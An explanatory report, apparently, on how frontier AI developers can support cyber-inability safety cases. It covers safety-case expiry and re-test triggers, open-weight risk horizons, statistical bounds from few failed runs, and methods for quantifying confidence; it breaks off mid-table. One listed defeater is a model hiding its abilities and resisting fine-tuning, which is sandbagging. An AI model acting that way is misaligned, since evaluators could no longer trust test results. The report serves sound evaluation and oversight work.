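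The router error in Zero Energy may have made the range easier than the one AISI had in mind, so the forecast may have been less wrong than it looks. Surprises also get more attention than tests that remain hard. For example, neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor GPT-6 Astra solved any of the hardest challenges in Irregular's tests of real products. Still, specialists with early access to the models underestimated progress several times in about a year. A developer with less information has little reason to expect its own forecasts to be more accurate, so it should set review dates earlier than the latest trend suggests.

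### Expiry dates, triggers and live safety cases

The simplest remedy is to give the safety case an expiry date. If a margin allows for growth by a factor of M and the doubling time is d months, the margin lasts d × log₂M months. A fourfold margin for successors would last 16 months at a doubling time of 8 months, but only about 9 months at 4.7. The date works only if the case lapses by default, so that the developer must test again or add safeguards and can't simply postpone the review.

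In December 2026, the NCSC advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, according to Help Net Security. An analysis could therefore be out of date after only 11 months. Diario TI adds that organisations should review risks they have already accepted. The NCSC was addressing defenders, but a developer's safety case depends on many of the same facts about attackers.

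A re-test trigger is a change that obliges the developer to test again, regardless of how much time has passed. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. It also called for tests every three months, to catch improvements in tools and fine-tuning. The 2024 version replaced the three-month interval with six months' worth of accumulated improvements. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress, while OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, used a twofold increase. OpenAI's 2025 revision gave more weight to deployment changes, such as allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights, and called for a new assessment if the earlier report no longer reasonably applied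 after such a change.

Triggers based on training catch successors well but can miss enhancements entirely. Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance on the relevant test more than a fivefold increase in training would. Anthropic's trigger is a fourfold increase, but these enhancements involved little or no further training. Time-based triggers cover this gap if the interval is short enough. Triggers based on changed circumstances are the most flexible, but they depend on the developer noticing the change and admitting that it matters, when doing so may delay a product.

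Monitoring can show how fast a margin is shrinking. A developer can keep the original model and a set of unpublished tasks, and rerun them whenever promising new agent software appears. If the model could complete 2-hour tasks at release and manages 3-hour tasks six months later, the length of task it can complete has grown by half, and the developer can compare that growth with the allowance in the safety case. Unlike the published trends, this measures one fixed model. It still misses tools that attackers build and keep private.

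A "dynamic" safety case connects such measurements to the argument. Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues proposed one in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), drawing on methods for self-driving cars, and demonstrated it on the cyber template. The developer attaches measurable indicators to claims, and software helps find the parts of the case that no longer match the evidence. This should make outdated test results harder to overlook. But the software can only check what somebody chose to measure, and an indicator may stop being informative. If a model already solves every task in a suite, its score can't rise as it improves, so an automatic check would not detect the improvement.

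### Released weights need a longer horizon

These remedies assume that the developer can still act when the case fails. Once the weights are published, the developer can do very little, because people keep their copies whatever a review finds. The margin therefore has to cover the whole period in which someone might use the model for an attack.

Suppose, for illustration, that each year new methods double the length of task a fixed model can complete, and that the danger level is 8 hours. A closed model that its developer reviews annually needs a twofold margin, so it must test below 4 hours. An open-weight model with a three-year horizon needs an eightfold margin, so it must test below 1 hour. With a five-year horizon, the limit would be 15 minutes. Gains from new methods presumably run out at some point for any fixed model, but nobody knows when.

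One reason to accept a shorter horizon is that attackers will move on to better models. GLM-5.2 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June 2026, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, overtook it in July. Few attackers would bother to improve GLM-5.2 once they could download something better. This is a reasonable argument about how much harm an old model adds, but it doesn't show that the model is incapable. Every developer could also use it to excuse the next release by saying that another company will soon publish something stronger.

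How quickly open models catch up also matters for closed ones, because it determines how long defenders have before others can use similar capabilities without safeguards. AISI measures the lag by finding the earlier closed model that an open one matches. On short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On the longer ranges, it matched Opus 4.5, released just under seven months before it. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

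How far Kimi K3 lags behind the leading models depends heavily on the comparison. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the American government's AI testing centre, found that Kimi K3 completed the simulated corporate attack The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete it only three months earlier. But Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, about as far as Opus 4.6, which was five months older, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In a test of writing exploits for flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome. The leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. A single figure for the lag hides these differences, and an inability claim about exploit writing could have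 held for Kimi K3 when a claim about attacking weakly defended networks did not.

The NCSC expects open models to reach capabilities comparable to GPT-6 Astra's during 2027, citing a lag of 4 to 6 months. Astra was released in September 2026, so AISI's estimated lag of 4 to 7 months would put this between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will reproduce the jumps that began with Mythos Preview. If they do, their developers will need a safety argument other than inability, and most of the safeguards they might cite stop working once the weights are public.

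## What do a few failed test runs prove statistically?

When evaluators report that a model never completed an attack, they often have only a few runs as evidence. Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3, for instance, each had ten attempts at The Last Ones. Even from a few failed runs, evaluators can calculate an upper limit on how often a model would plausibly succeed.

### The bound on a string of failures

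A fictional Model M fails all 20 of its runs on a range that simulates a corporate network. If the runs are independent and each has a true chance p of success, the chance that all 20 fail is (1 − p)²⁰. If p were 30%, this would happen less than once in a thousand times, so the failures make 30% hard to believe. If p were 10%, it would happen 12% of the time, so the failures don't rule out 10%.

By convention, statisticians reject values of p that would have given the observed result less than a 5% chance. The upper bound for n failures is therefore the value of p at which that chance is exactly 5%:

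(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For Model M, this gives 13.9%. When p is small, the bound is roughly 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. It follows from taking logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. The right side is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p.

| Failed runs (n) | 95% upper bound on p | Rule of three | Chance of at least one success in 20 tries, if p is at the bound |
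|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 99.8% |
| 20 (Model M) | 14% | 15% | 95% |
| 59 | 5% | 5.1% | 64% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% | 45% |
| 299 | 1% | 1% | 18% |
| 1,169 | 0.26% | 0.26% | 5% |

The last column matters most for a safety case because an attacker can try again. At the upper bound, an attacker who makes 20 independent tries with Model M has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, because the bound is the value of p at which 20 failures in a row have only a 5% chance. To bring the attacker's chance down to 5%, the evaluators would need 1,169 failures and no successes. At $168 a run, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes on Zero Energy, those runs would cost nearly $200,000.

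The bound is a worst case, and Model M's true chance may well be zero. A Bayesian analysis gives a less extreme figure by combining the results with a prior, which is how likely each value of p seemed before the test. If every value seemed equally likely, the chance of at least one success in 20 further tries is 20/41, or about 49%. Under that prior, the model's expected success rate before the test is 50%, which is too high for most weak models. A developer could argue for a lower prior, but would need evidence other than the 20 failures.

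### Reading published results

The same reasoning gives a lower bound when every run succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy, AISI's hardened network, in 12 of 12 runs. Its true success rate in that set-up is therefore at least 0.05^(1/12), or about 78%, with 95% confidence. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, so its bound is 76%.

Help Net Security reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same range, but not how many runs it had. Three failures would leave an upper bound of 63% on its success rate, and twelve would leave 22%.

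Ten runs are also too few to separate a model that can't complete an attack from one that occasionally can. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time, and its developer could then report that it never finished. GPT-5.5 completed the range twice in ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A model with a true success rate of 20% would still fail all ten about 11% of the time.

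*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) found the same problem in tests of whether AI agents damage the systems they work on. One model did damage in 4 of 16 runs of a task, so an audit that ran the task once would probably have missed the damage. Where a model did no damage in eight runs, the paper gives an interval of 0 to 37% for the damage rate and the label "no damage observed", which is more accurate than calling the model safe.

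### Why 20 runs may count for fewer

The formula assumes that runs are independent, but runs on one range share a prompt, tools, agent software and network. If a necessary program is missing, all 20 runs may fail for that reason. The bound then describes Model M's chance of success without the program, a restriction an attacker wouldn't face. Runs can also influence each other directly, as in AISI's July incident, when one agent left accounts that later agents used.

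Reducing the randomness of a model's answers doesn't help. Evaluators can lower the temperature, a setting that controls this randomness, until the model always picks its most likely answer. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against doing this just to get steadier scores. A model that normally answers a true-or-false question correctly 40% of the time would then get it wrong every time, so evaluators would see only failures.

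A more serious problem is that test tasks are only a sample of the possible tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the American standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the broader set of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

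Model M's 14% bound is of the first kind, because it concerns one simulated network. If the developer's claim is about corporate networks in general, each network counts as one observation, and Model M has been tested on only one, where it failed. With n = 1, the upper bound is 95%.

Miller's analysis separates the two sources of uncertainty. If a test has M tasks with K attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

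(variance between tasks + average variance within a task / K) / M.

More attempts at each task shrink only the second term. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, a second attempt at each task cuts the variance by a third, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) found this limit in practice when it tested three leading models on 387 computer-use scenarios, with 20 runs per sampled configuration. Results for individual apps still had wide intervals after thousands of runs, because differences between apps accounted for most of the uncertainty.

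Suppose the 20 runs consisted of five on each of four networks. The intraclass correlation measures how alike attempts at the same task are, from 0 (no more alike than attempts at different tasks) to 1 (always the same result). *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office-work agents, measured it at 0.48 in a pilot. At that value, the usual approximation makes 20 runs equivalent to 20 / (1 + 4 × 0.48), or about 7 independent runs, and the upper bound rises from 14% to about 35%. Counting each network as one observation raises it to 53%. For a claim about networks in general, evaluators would learn more from one run on each of 20 networks.

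Evaluators normally correct for this with clustered standard errors, which allow for similar results within a task. In one reading test that Miller analysed, where many questions shared a passage, the clustered standard error was three times the uncorrected one. Evaluators can also resample whole tasks instead of single runs, as *ClawsBench* does. Neither method works for Model M, because when every run fails the results don't vary and both methods give an error of zero. The developer has to use a correlation from similar tests or count each task once.

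All these corrections treat the tasks as random draws from a wider population of tasks, though people usually choose them deliberately. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) points out that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

### When "no significant difference" means too little data

The Decoder reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the first version. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives a p-value of 0.37, so two equally capable versions could easily produce a gap this large by chance. The difference is not statistically significant, but ten runs each are too few to conclude that the versions are equally capable.

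A developer can wrongly conclude that a model is safe because it did not do significantly better than a human baseline. Suppose cybersecurity apprentices solve 30% of a set of tasks, and the developer tests the model on 20 of them. At the usual 5% significance level, the model counts as better only if it solves at least 10. A model with a true success rate of 40% would still pass as safe about 76% of the time. Testing on fewer tasks makes it even easier for a dangerous model to pass. With five tasks, the same model would pass 91% of the time.

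A test's power is its chance of detecting a difference of a given size. Miller calculates that, under plausible assumptions, 80% power to detect a three-point difference between two models takes about 969 independent questions. AISI's suite has 95 short tasks, according to Digital Watch. By Miller's formula, the smallest difference it could reliably detect with one attempt at each task is about 19 points, and unlimited attempts would reduce that only to about 10. GPT-5.5 led Mythos Preview by less than three points on the suite's expert-level tasks (71.4% to 68.6%), which is too small a difference for the suite to detect reliably.

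An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by starting from the assumption that the model differs from the baseline by more than an acceptable margin. The developer needs enough data to reject that assumption. A full equivalence test checks for differences in both directions, but a safety case only needs to show that the model isn't too capable. The developer states a limit on the model's success rate before testing, and the model passes only if the upper bound on that rate falls below the limit.

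In the example, the limit is 30%, the apprentices' success rate. With 20 tasks, a model passes only if it solves two or fewer, and a model with a true success rate of 40% would pass less than 1% of the time. With five tasks, no model could pass, because failing all five still leaves an upper bound of 45% on the success rate. Under this rule, more testing helps a developer whose model is weak. A model with a true success rate of 10% would pass 68% of the time with 20 tasks and 90% of the time with 40.

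By the same standard, Model M's 20 failures are too few to support a claim that it succeeds less than 5% of the time. That claim would require 59 failures. In an uplift trial, the developer would name the largest uplift it could accept, and the upper end of the interval around the measured uplift would have to fall below that limit.

The 30% baseline is uncertain too. If it came from three successes among ten apprentices, the 95% interval for their true success rate runs from 7% to 65%. Treating 30% as exact would overstate how well the test separates the model from an apprentice.

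### Guidance on error bars, and who follows it

Miller (Anthropic, November 2024) recommended that evaluators report a standard error with every score, along with the number of questions and, if they are grouped, the number of clusters. The method relies on the fact that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve (the central limit theorem). For a pass rate s over n questions, the 95% interval is s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n).

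This formula is useless for Model M. With s = 0, the interval has zero width, which would mean that 20 failures prove inability with certainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) makes this objection and shows that the method is also unreliable for small tests with less extreme scores. In its simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples single results, also gives a zero-width interval for Model M, because resampling 20 failures always gives 20 failures. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), 95% bootstrap intervals for pass-or-fail data contained the true value only 69% of the time with samples of 15. The Wilson interval, an older formula designed for proportions, contained it 96% of the time.

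Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals and consider the exact Clopper–Pearson interval wider than necessary. The formula 1 − 0.05^(1/n) is the one-sided version of that exact interval. For Model M, it gives a bound of 14%, while a one-sided Wilson bound would be 12%. The exact bound seems better for an inability claim because understating the risk is worse than overstating it.

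Reports should also state whether a bound is one-sided. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) gives a one-sided bound of about 7% for 0 of 40 and a two-sided bound of 2.6% for 0 of 140. A two-sided interval puts only 2.5% in each tail, so using one would raise Model M's bound to 17%.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for chemical and biological evaluations, requires reports to include at least a measure of statistical uncertainty, and gives full credit only if they also state the number of runs. In a 2026 publication, NIST asks evaluators to say which kind of accuracy they are estimating, and recommends statistical models that separate variation between questions from variation within each question. These models can give narrower intervals, but they need more assumptions.

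*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) found that many agent benchmarks report a single run with no interval. *FlyAOC* (2026) lists SWE-bench, WebArena, GAIA, AgentBench and OSWorld among the influential benchmarks that published scores without formal intervals, and attributes this to the cost of long agent runs. Some newer work does report intervals, including *ClawsBench*, which gives them by task, and METR's time horizons. In cyber evaluations, even a plain count such as "12 of 12" lets readers calculate the bound themselves. Averages such as Irregular's 52% and 51% on evasion tasks cannot show that two models are equally good unless readers also know the number of tasks and runs.

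### Errors that no interval covers

These intervals account only for chance variation, not for a poor proxy or weak elicitation. Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) reports that, after GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy, AISI said the model might succeed with more time, more computing power or a different set-up. More failures under the original conditions would lower the upper bound on its success rate without testing any of those possibilities.

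A weak set-up can cause far more error than the confidence interval covers. GPT-4o first scored 26 of 85 on Palisade's hacking tasks, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 22% to 41%. The same model later reached 93%.

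## Can the doubts in a safety case be combined into one number?

No confidence interval covers whether the tasks are realistic, whether the evaluators tried hard enough or whether executives would withdraw a profitable model. These are matters of judgement, and somebody approving a release would like to know the combined effect of these doubts. Safety engineers have proposed ways to calculate this for nearly two decades. Barrett and colleagues tried one of them on a small part of the cyber template. Although every number they put in was at least 60%, one formula gave a confidence of zero and another gave about 20%.

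### Assurance 2.0 puts logic before numbers

They used a method called Assurance 2.0, invented by Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI. It has three stages and uses probabilities only after the argument has been judged sound.

In the first stage, the author builds an argument in which every step is deductive, so that a claim must be true if everything supporting it is true. If a step falls short of this, the author has to write the missing assumption down as a side-claim. Evidence is never certain, so the author also has to weigh it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, want evidence that can tell a claim from its opposite, and one measure they mention is the logarithm of

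P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false).

Suppose the claim is that a model cannot find vulnerabilities, and the evidence is that it failed a test suite. An incapable model would always fail. If a capable model would also fail half the time because of weak elicitation, the likelihood ratio is 2, so the failure only doubles the odds that the model is incapable. If a capable model would fail only 5% of the time, the ratio is 20. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers on these probabilities, and think "low", "medium" and "high" are enough to expose weak evidence.

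The second stage is a search for defeaters. Until somebody has dealt with a defeater, the claim it casts doubt on and every claim above it count as unsupported. The search ends when the argument is "indefeasible", meaning the people responsible are confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision.

In the third stage, the developer must assess the risk that each residual doubt poses. Small doubts can add up, so their number matters as well as their size. Barrett and colleagues found a circularity in this step. The template relies on monitoring to deal with attacks whose risk nobody can assess in advance, but if some doubt about the monitoring remains, the developer has to assess that same risk.

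### Two formulas and a seven-part example

In this method, confidence in a claim is the subjective probability that it is true, and doubt is one minus confidence. Suppose a claim depends on n parts, all of which must hold, with confidences c₁ to cₙ. Assurance 2.0 originally offered two ways to calculate confidence in the claim from these values.

- **Sum of doubts:** confidence ≥ 1 − [(1 − c₁) + … + (1 − cₙ)], or zero if this is negative.
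- **Product:** confidence = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ.

With two parts at 80% each, the first formula gives at least 60% and the second gives 64%. The product assumes that the parts are independent. The sum of doubts needs no such assumption, because the chance that at least one part fails can never exceed the sum of the separate chances. The first formula therefore gives a true lower bound, which is reached when the failures never coincide. Barrett and colleagues write that the sum also assumes independence, but this is incorrect.

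Barrett and colleagues applied both formulas, using made-up probabilities, to their illustrative claim that the developer could detect a novel attack and withdraw the model within seven days.

| Part of the argument | Confidence in the claim, given its evidence | Confidence in the side-claim |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects the attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| The developer revises the safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 |
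| The developer takes the model offline within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| These steps follow one another without delay | – | 0.8 |

For the three main claims alone, the sum-of-doubts formula gives a confidence of 0.3 and the product formula gives 0.43. Including the four side-claims brings the total doubt to 1.5, so the sum-of-doubts formula gives zero. The product falls to 0.17, which Barrett and colleagues round to 0.2.

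They also calculated that 95% confidence in the seven-day claim would require about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven parts, if all were equally certain, by either formula (0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.993). A complete safety case is much larger. If it had 70 parts, each would need about 99.93% to reach the same 95% overall. At 99.3% each, the product would be about 61%. Barrett and colleagues expected that even 99.3% would be extremely hard to reach for claims about what monitoring will catch or what executives will do.

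The result of 0.17 is the chance that all seven parts hold, but the seven-day claim could be true even if some of them failed. For example, if detection took two days, revision three and withdrawal one, the developer would finish in six days despite missing the one-day target for detection. Missing the seven-day deadline also might not harm anyone, so it would be badly wrong to read 0.17 as an 83% chance of disaster. The number describes how well this particular argument supports the claim.

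### Fifty simulated experts

One established way to get inputs for the formulas is the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They gave the copies 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst, and ran up to five rounds, stopping early if the estimates were close enough together. The final average gave the most weight to the copies whose answers changed least between rounds.

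They asked this panel how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to hold. For seven of them, the estimates ranged from 62% (evaluators cannot see every enhancement others have made) to 73% (attackers may have better fine-tuning data). The panel put the eighth, that a model hides its abilities and resists fine-tuning, at 19%. Across ten repeats of the procedure, each defeater's estimate had a standard deviation of only 4 to 7 percentage points.

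They had first tested the method on 100 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the website's human forecasters, meaning its probabilities were closer to how often events happened, even though the humans could use months of more recent news. Its members also tended to disagree more on questions the panel got wrong, but this result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

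This is some evidence that the panel's answers are informative, but we can't infer much from it about the defeaters. Calibration alone is a weak test, because if 40% of the events on a list happen, a forecaster who answers 40% every time is perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. The Metaculus questions also had deadlines and definite answers. It is much less clear what would settle whether "evaluators may bias tasks under pressure", and the panel may have been rating how plausible the worry sounded. The seven estimates are all within 11 points of each other, although they concern matters as different as state secrecy and the scoring of tests.

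Agreement among the copies adds little evidence, because they share the same training and therefore many of the same mistakes. The correction for related test runs also applies here. If the errors of 50 experts have a correlation of 0.5, the panel is worth about two independent experts (50 / (1 + 49 × 0.5) ≈ 2), and at 0.9 it is worth barely more than one. Nobody has measured the correlation for these copies, but giving one model 40 job titles probably doesn't reduce it much. The small variation between runs shows that the method is repeatable, but not that it is accurate. Barrett and colleagues count repeatability as one of the method's main advantages. They also suggest adding human experts to the panel, which should help more than adding copies.

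### What the numbers are good for

The usual argument for numbers is that words are vague. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, cite the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, where different understandings of the phrase "fair chance" contributed to a major failure.

Developers can also use the numbers to see where more work would help most. In the seven-part example, Barrett and colleagues compared the effects of refuting two defeaters. Refuting the one about detection would raise its input from 0.6 to 0.85 and the product from 0.17 to 0.25. Refuting the one about executives would raise its input from 0.8 to 0.9 and the product to only 0.20. They also judged the detection defeater easier to investigate and more likely to hold, so they would start with it.

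Under the product formula, the first improvement multiplies the result by 0.85/0.6, or about 1.42, and the second by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.13, whatever the other five inputs are. Even if those five were so wrong that the total was meaningless, the first improvement would still raise the result more. According to Barrett and colleagues, Assurance 2.0's inventors give a similar warning about their method: the absolute values for higher-level claims mean little, and people should use them to compare versions of an argument or decide where to work next. The inventors also recommend the calculation mainly for less critical systems, which would exclude a model that might help someone attack a power grid.

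### The case against

Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Challenger disaster as an example of harm from relying on numbers. Engineers had serious concerns about how the space shuttle's seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that didn't reflect those concerns.

The most systematic criticism comes from Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, who examined 12 methods for quantifying confidence. According to *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024), Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce published examples and mostly either failed or got implausible results. They also found that the inventors usually illustrated their methods with examples instead of testing them in experiments or against historical cases. They concluded that the methods needed further validation before anyone used them to help decide whether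 to put a critical system into service.

Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on real safety cases. One had a positive opinion of quantitative methods, 13 had a negative one, and five had no opinion or an unclear one. Some doubted that anyone could reliably reduce qualitative evidence to a single number. The one supporter had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful estimates. Interviewees most often gained confidence through review by colleagues, searching for defeaters and working through checklists. The interviewers recruited people from their own professional networks, so the proportions may not hold for the whole profession, though the gap is wide.

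Both formulas also penalise careful work, because adding any part with less than complete confidence lowers the total. In the seven-part example, a developer who left out the four side-claims would report 43%, while one who wrote them down would report 17%, even though both arguments depend on the same assumptions. If a regulator set a minimum score, developers would have a reason to write shorter safety cases and leave assumptions unstated. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors adjust the result upwards to reward a more rigorous argument, but Barrett and colleagues point out that such adjustments are subjective and make cases harder to compare.

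The formulas also don't specify how doubts are related to each other. By the simulated panel's estimates, the chance that none of the eight defeaters held would be about 0.03%, or one in 3,700, if they were independent. If they tended to hold or fail together, it could be as high as 27%, almost a thousand times greater. Some surely are related. Commercial pressure, for instance, could lead evaluators to choose convenient tasks and also make executives reluctant to withdraw the model.

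### The 2025 revision

In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby largely accepted this criticism of their formulas. They wrote that both formulas give very low values that hardly depend on the argument's structure, and that they no longer recommend either for general use. In their new method, the formula depends on how the parts support the claim. The table shows their example, which has three parts with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

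| How the parts support the claim | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and nobody knows how they are related | Sum of doubts | 55% |
| All are needed, and they are independent | Product | 61% |
| Each builds on the one before | Product of conditional confidences (90%, 89%, 95%) | 76% |
| Each deals with a separate share of the concerns (50%, 30%, 20%) | Weighted average | 86.5% |
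| One covers everything that the others cover | Highest single confidence | 90% |
| Each is independent evidence for the same claim | One minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

Depending on the formula, the same three confidences can give anything from 55% to 99.7%. Having several formulas removes the penalty for thoroughness in some arguments, because a second line of evidence can now raise confidence. But the choice of formula also matters more than any likely error in the inputs, and a developer who wants a high number could pick whichever of the six rows gives one.

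The weighted average can overstate confidence in a cyber case. Suppose a developer is 95% confident that conventional attacks pose no unacceptable risk, 50% confident that novel ones pose none, and thinks conventional attacks account for 90% of the concern. The average is 90.5%. But the top claim is that neither kind poses an unacceptable risk, and the chance of that could be as low as 45%. Averaging makes sense if only one of the two situations will arise, but a released model will face both, and attackers can concentrate on whichever is less well defended.

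The last row depends on the evidence being independent. If two teams test a model and each is 90% sure that it lacks a capability, the formula gives 99%. But both teams probably use similar agent software and know the same published techniques, so they could easily miss the same thing, in which case the second test adds nothing and the answer is still 90%. Bloomfield and Rushby handle this with a side-claim that the evidence is independent. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and an automated analysis of the code gives 90%. Together they give 99.5%, but multiplying by 90% confidence in their independence brings this down to about 89.5%, which is less than testing gave alone. Evidence that turns out to be redundant shouldn't lower confidence. If the developer instead used 95% for the case where the two aren't independent, the result would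 be about 99% (0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%).

Bloomfield and Rushby also reworked the seven-day example. Each step builds on the one before, so they consider the product correct. They get 21.8% before counting the last side-claim, the same discouraging result as the old method gave. They say their method avoids the counterexamples that Graydon and Holloway found for other approaches. Avoiding those counterexamples is useful, but it is a lower standard than testing whether the calculated confidence matches how systems turn out.

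### Other ways of keeping score

A Bayesian network represents related doubts in a diagram of which factors affect which others, with a table of probabilities for each factor. Suppose there is an even chance that a developer is under strong commercial pressure. Under pressure, there is a 60% chance that its tasks are fair and an independent 60% chance that it would withdraw the model. Without pressure, both are certain. Each claim is then 80% likely overall, but the chance that both hold is 68%, compared with the 64% found by multiplying the two probabilities. In a case with many shared causes, the difference could be much larger.

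Bloomfield and Rushby recommend such networks for the parts of an argument with complicated dependencies. In their made-up example about software testing, the network gave a 33% chance that faulty software would pass, which fell to 13% when the specification had to be checked first. They say they chose the probabilities arbitrarily, and they value the exercise mainly because it makes people think about how the parts of the argument are connected. The drawback is that a network needs many more inputs. If one claim depends on seven yes-or-no factors, a full table has 128 entries, and experts would have to guess most of them.

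Dempster–Shafer theory splits confidence into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. A developer who knows almost nothing about attackers' private tools might assign 0.1 to belief, 0.1 to disbelief and 0.8 to uncertainty. Another, with plenty of evidence pointing both ways, might assign 0.5, 0.5 and zero. An ordinary probability would be 50% in both cases, hiding the difference. The theory suits inability claims because ignorance is often their main problem. However, some versions require several extra numbers for every step of the argument. Half of the 12 methods that Graydon and Holloway criticised were based on this theory or close relatives of it.

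The simplest alternative is to count how many of the known defeaters have been resolved. If a developer has resolved five of eight, the score is 5|8, which is read as "five out of eight" and not as a probability. The template would score 0|8, because it suggests mitigations for a hypothetical model and nobody has carried them out. A count is easy to check and avoids false precision, but it gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one. It can also reward a lazy search, since a developer who found only two defeaters and resolved both would score 2|2. Diemert and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether resolving a defeater should raise confidence or only restore it to its earlier level.

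### From test scores to expected harm

All these methods measure confidence in a claim. A developer can instead put a probability inside the claim, for example "the chance of more than $1 billion of cyber harm in a year is below 1%". Barrett and colleagues point out that a modest claim like this may be easier to support than a claim of no risk. But supporting it requires a link between test scores and harm, which Goemans and colleagues considered missing.

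The arithmetic is simple enough:

expected yearly loss = attempts × success rate in tests × share of that success that carries over to real targets × loss per successful attack.

Model M failed all 20 runs on a simulated network. This gives its success rate there an upper bound of 14%, and a prior that treats every rate as equally likely gives an average of about 4.5%. If attackers made 1,000 attempts a year, each success caused $1 million of damage, and between 5% and 50% of the simulated success rate carried over to real companies, the expected annual loss could be anywhere from about $2 million to $70 million. If the model instead failed all of 299 runs, the upper bound would fall to 1% and the highest figure to $5 million, but the tenfold uncertainty over real companies would remain and the number of attempts would still be a guess. An average also doesn't show how likely rare disasters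 are, and most safety objectives are about those. If the claim concerns uplift, the developer also has to subtract the damage that attackers would have done without the model.

The overall estimate then has to include doubt about the argument itself. Suppose a developer claims that the yearly chance of a disaster is 1% and is 80% confident in the argument for that claim. Suppose also that the chance is 10% if the argument is wrong. The overall chance is then 2.8% (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%), and most of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

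This makes very strict risk limits almost impossible to support. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues limits the risk of a mass-casualty event to one in ten million per year. Suppose a developer is 99% confident in its argument that a model meets this limit, and that the annual risk is one in a thousand if the argument is wrong. The 1% of doubt alone then contributes an annual risk of one in 100,000, a hundred times the limit.

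Aircraft makers do meet targets of this kind. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) put the limit on catastrophic failures at about one in a billion flight hours, which would take around 115,000 years to demonstrate by testing alone. Without other information, a system that has run for n hours without failing has only about an even chance of running for another n hours without failing. If engineers already have good reason to be 95% confident that it contains no critical faults, the same test supports a forecast about ten times as long. That prior confidence comes from how they designed and checked the aircraft, and Bloomfield and Rushby say it requires a near-complete understanding of how the system works.

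Nobody has that kind of understanding of a frontier model. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the person approving a release write down what they understand about the model and the argument, what they don't, and whether the gaps matter. It also presents tests of this understanding, but nobody had taken them yet.

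## How do developers and evaluators report confidence in cyber capability now?

Developers rarely give a probability that a model has a dangerous capability. Instead, they announce whether it has reached a threshold, and their wording varies with how sure they are. OpenAI used four different wordings for cyber capability between November 2025 and September 2026, so its documents allow a fairly direct comparison.

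| Wording | Example | Evidence behind it | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
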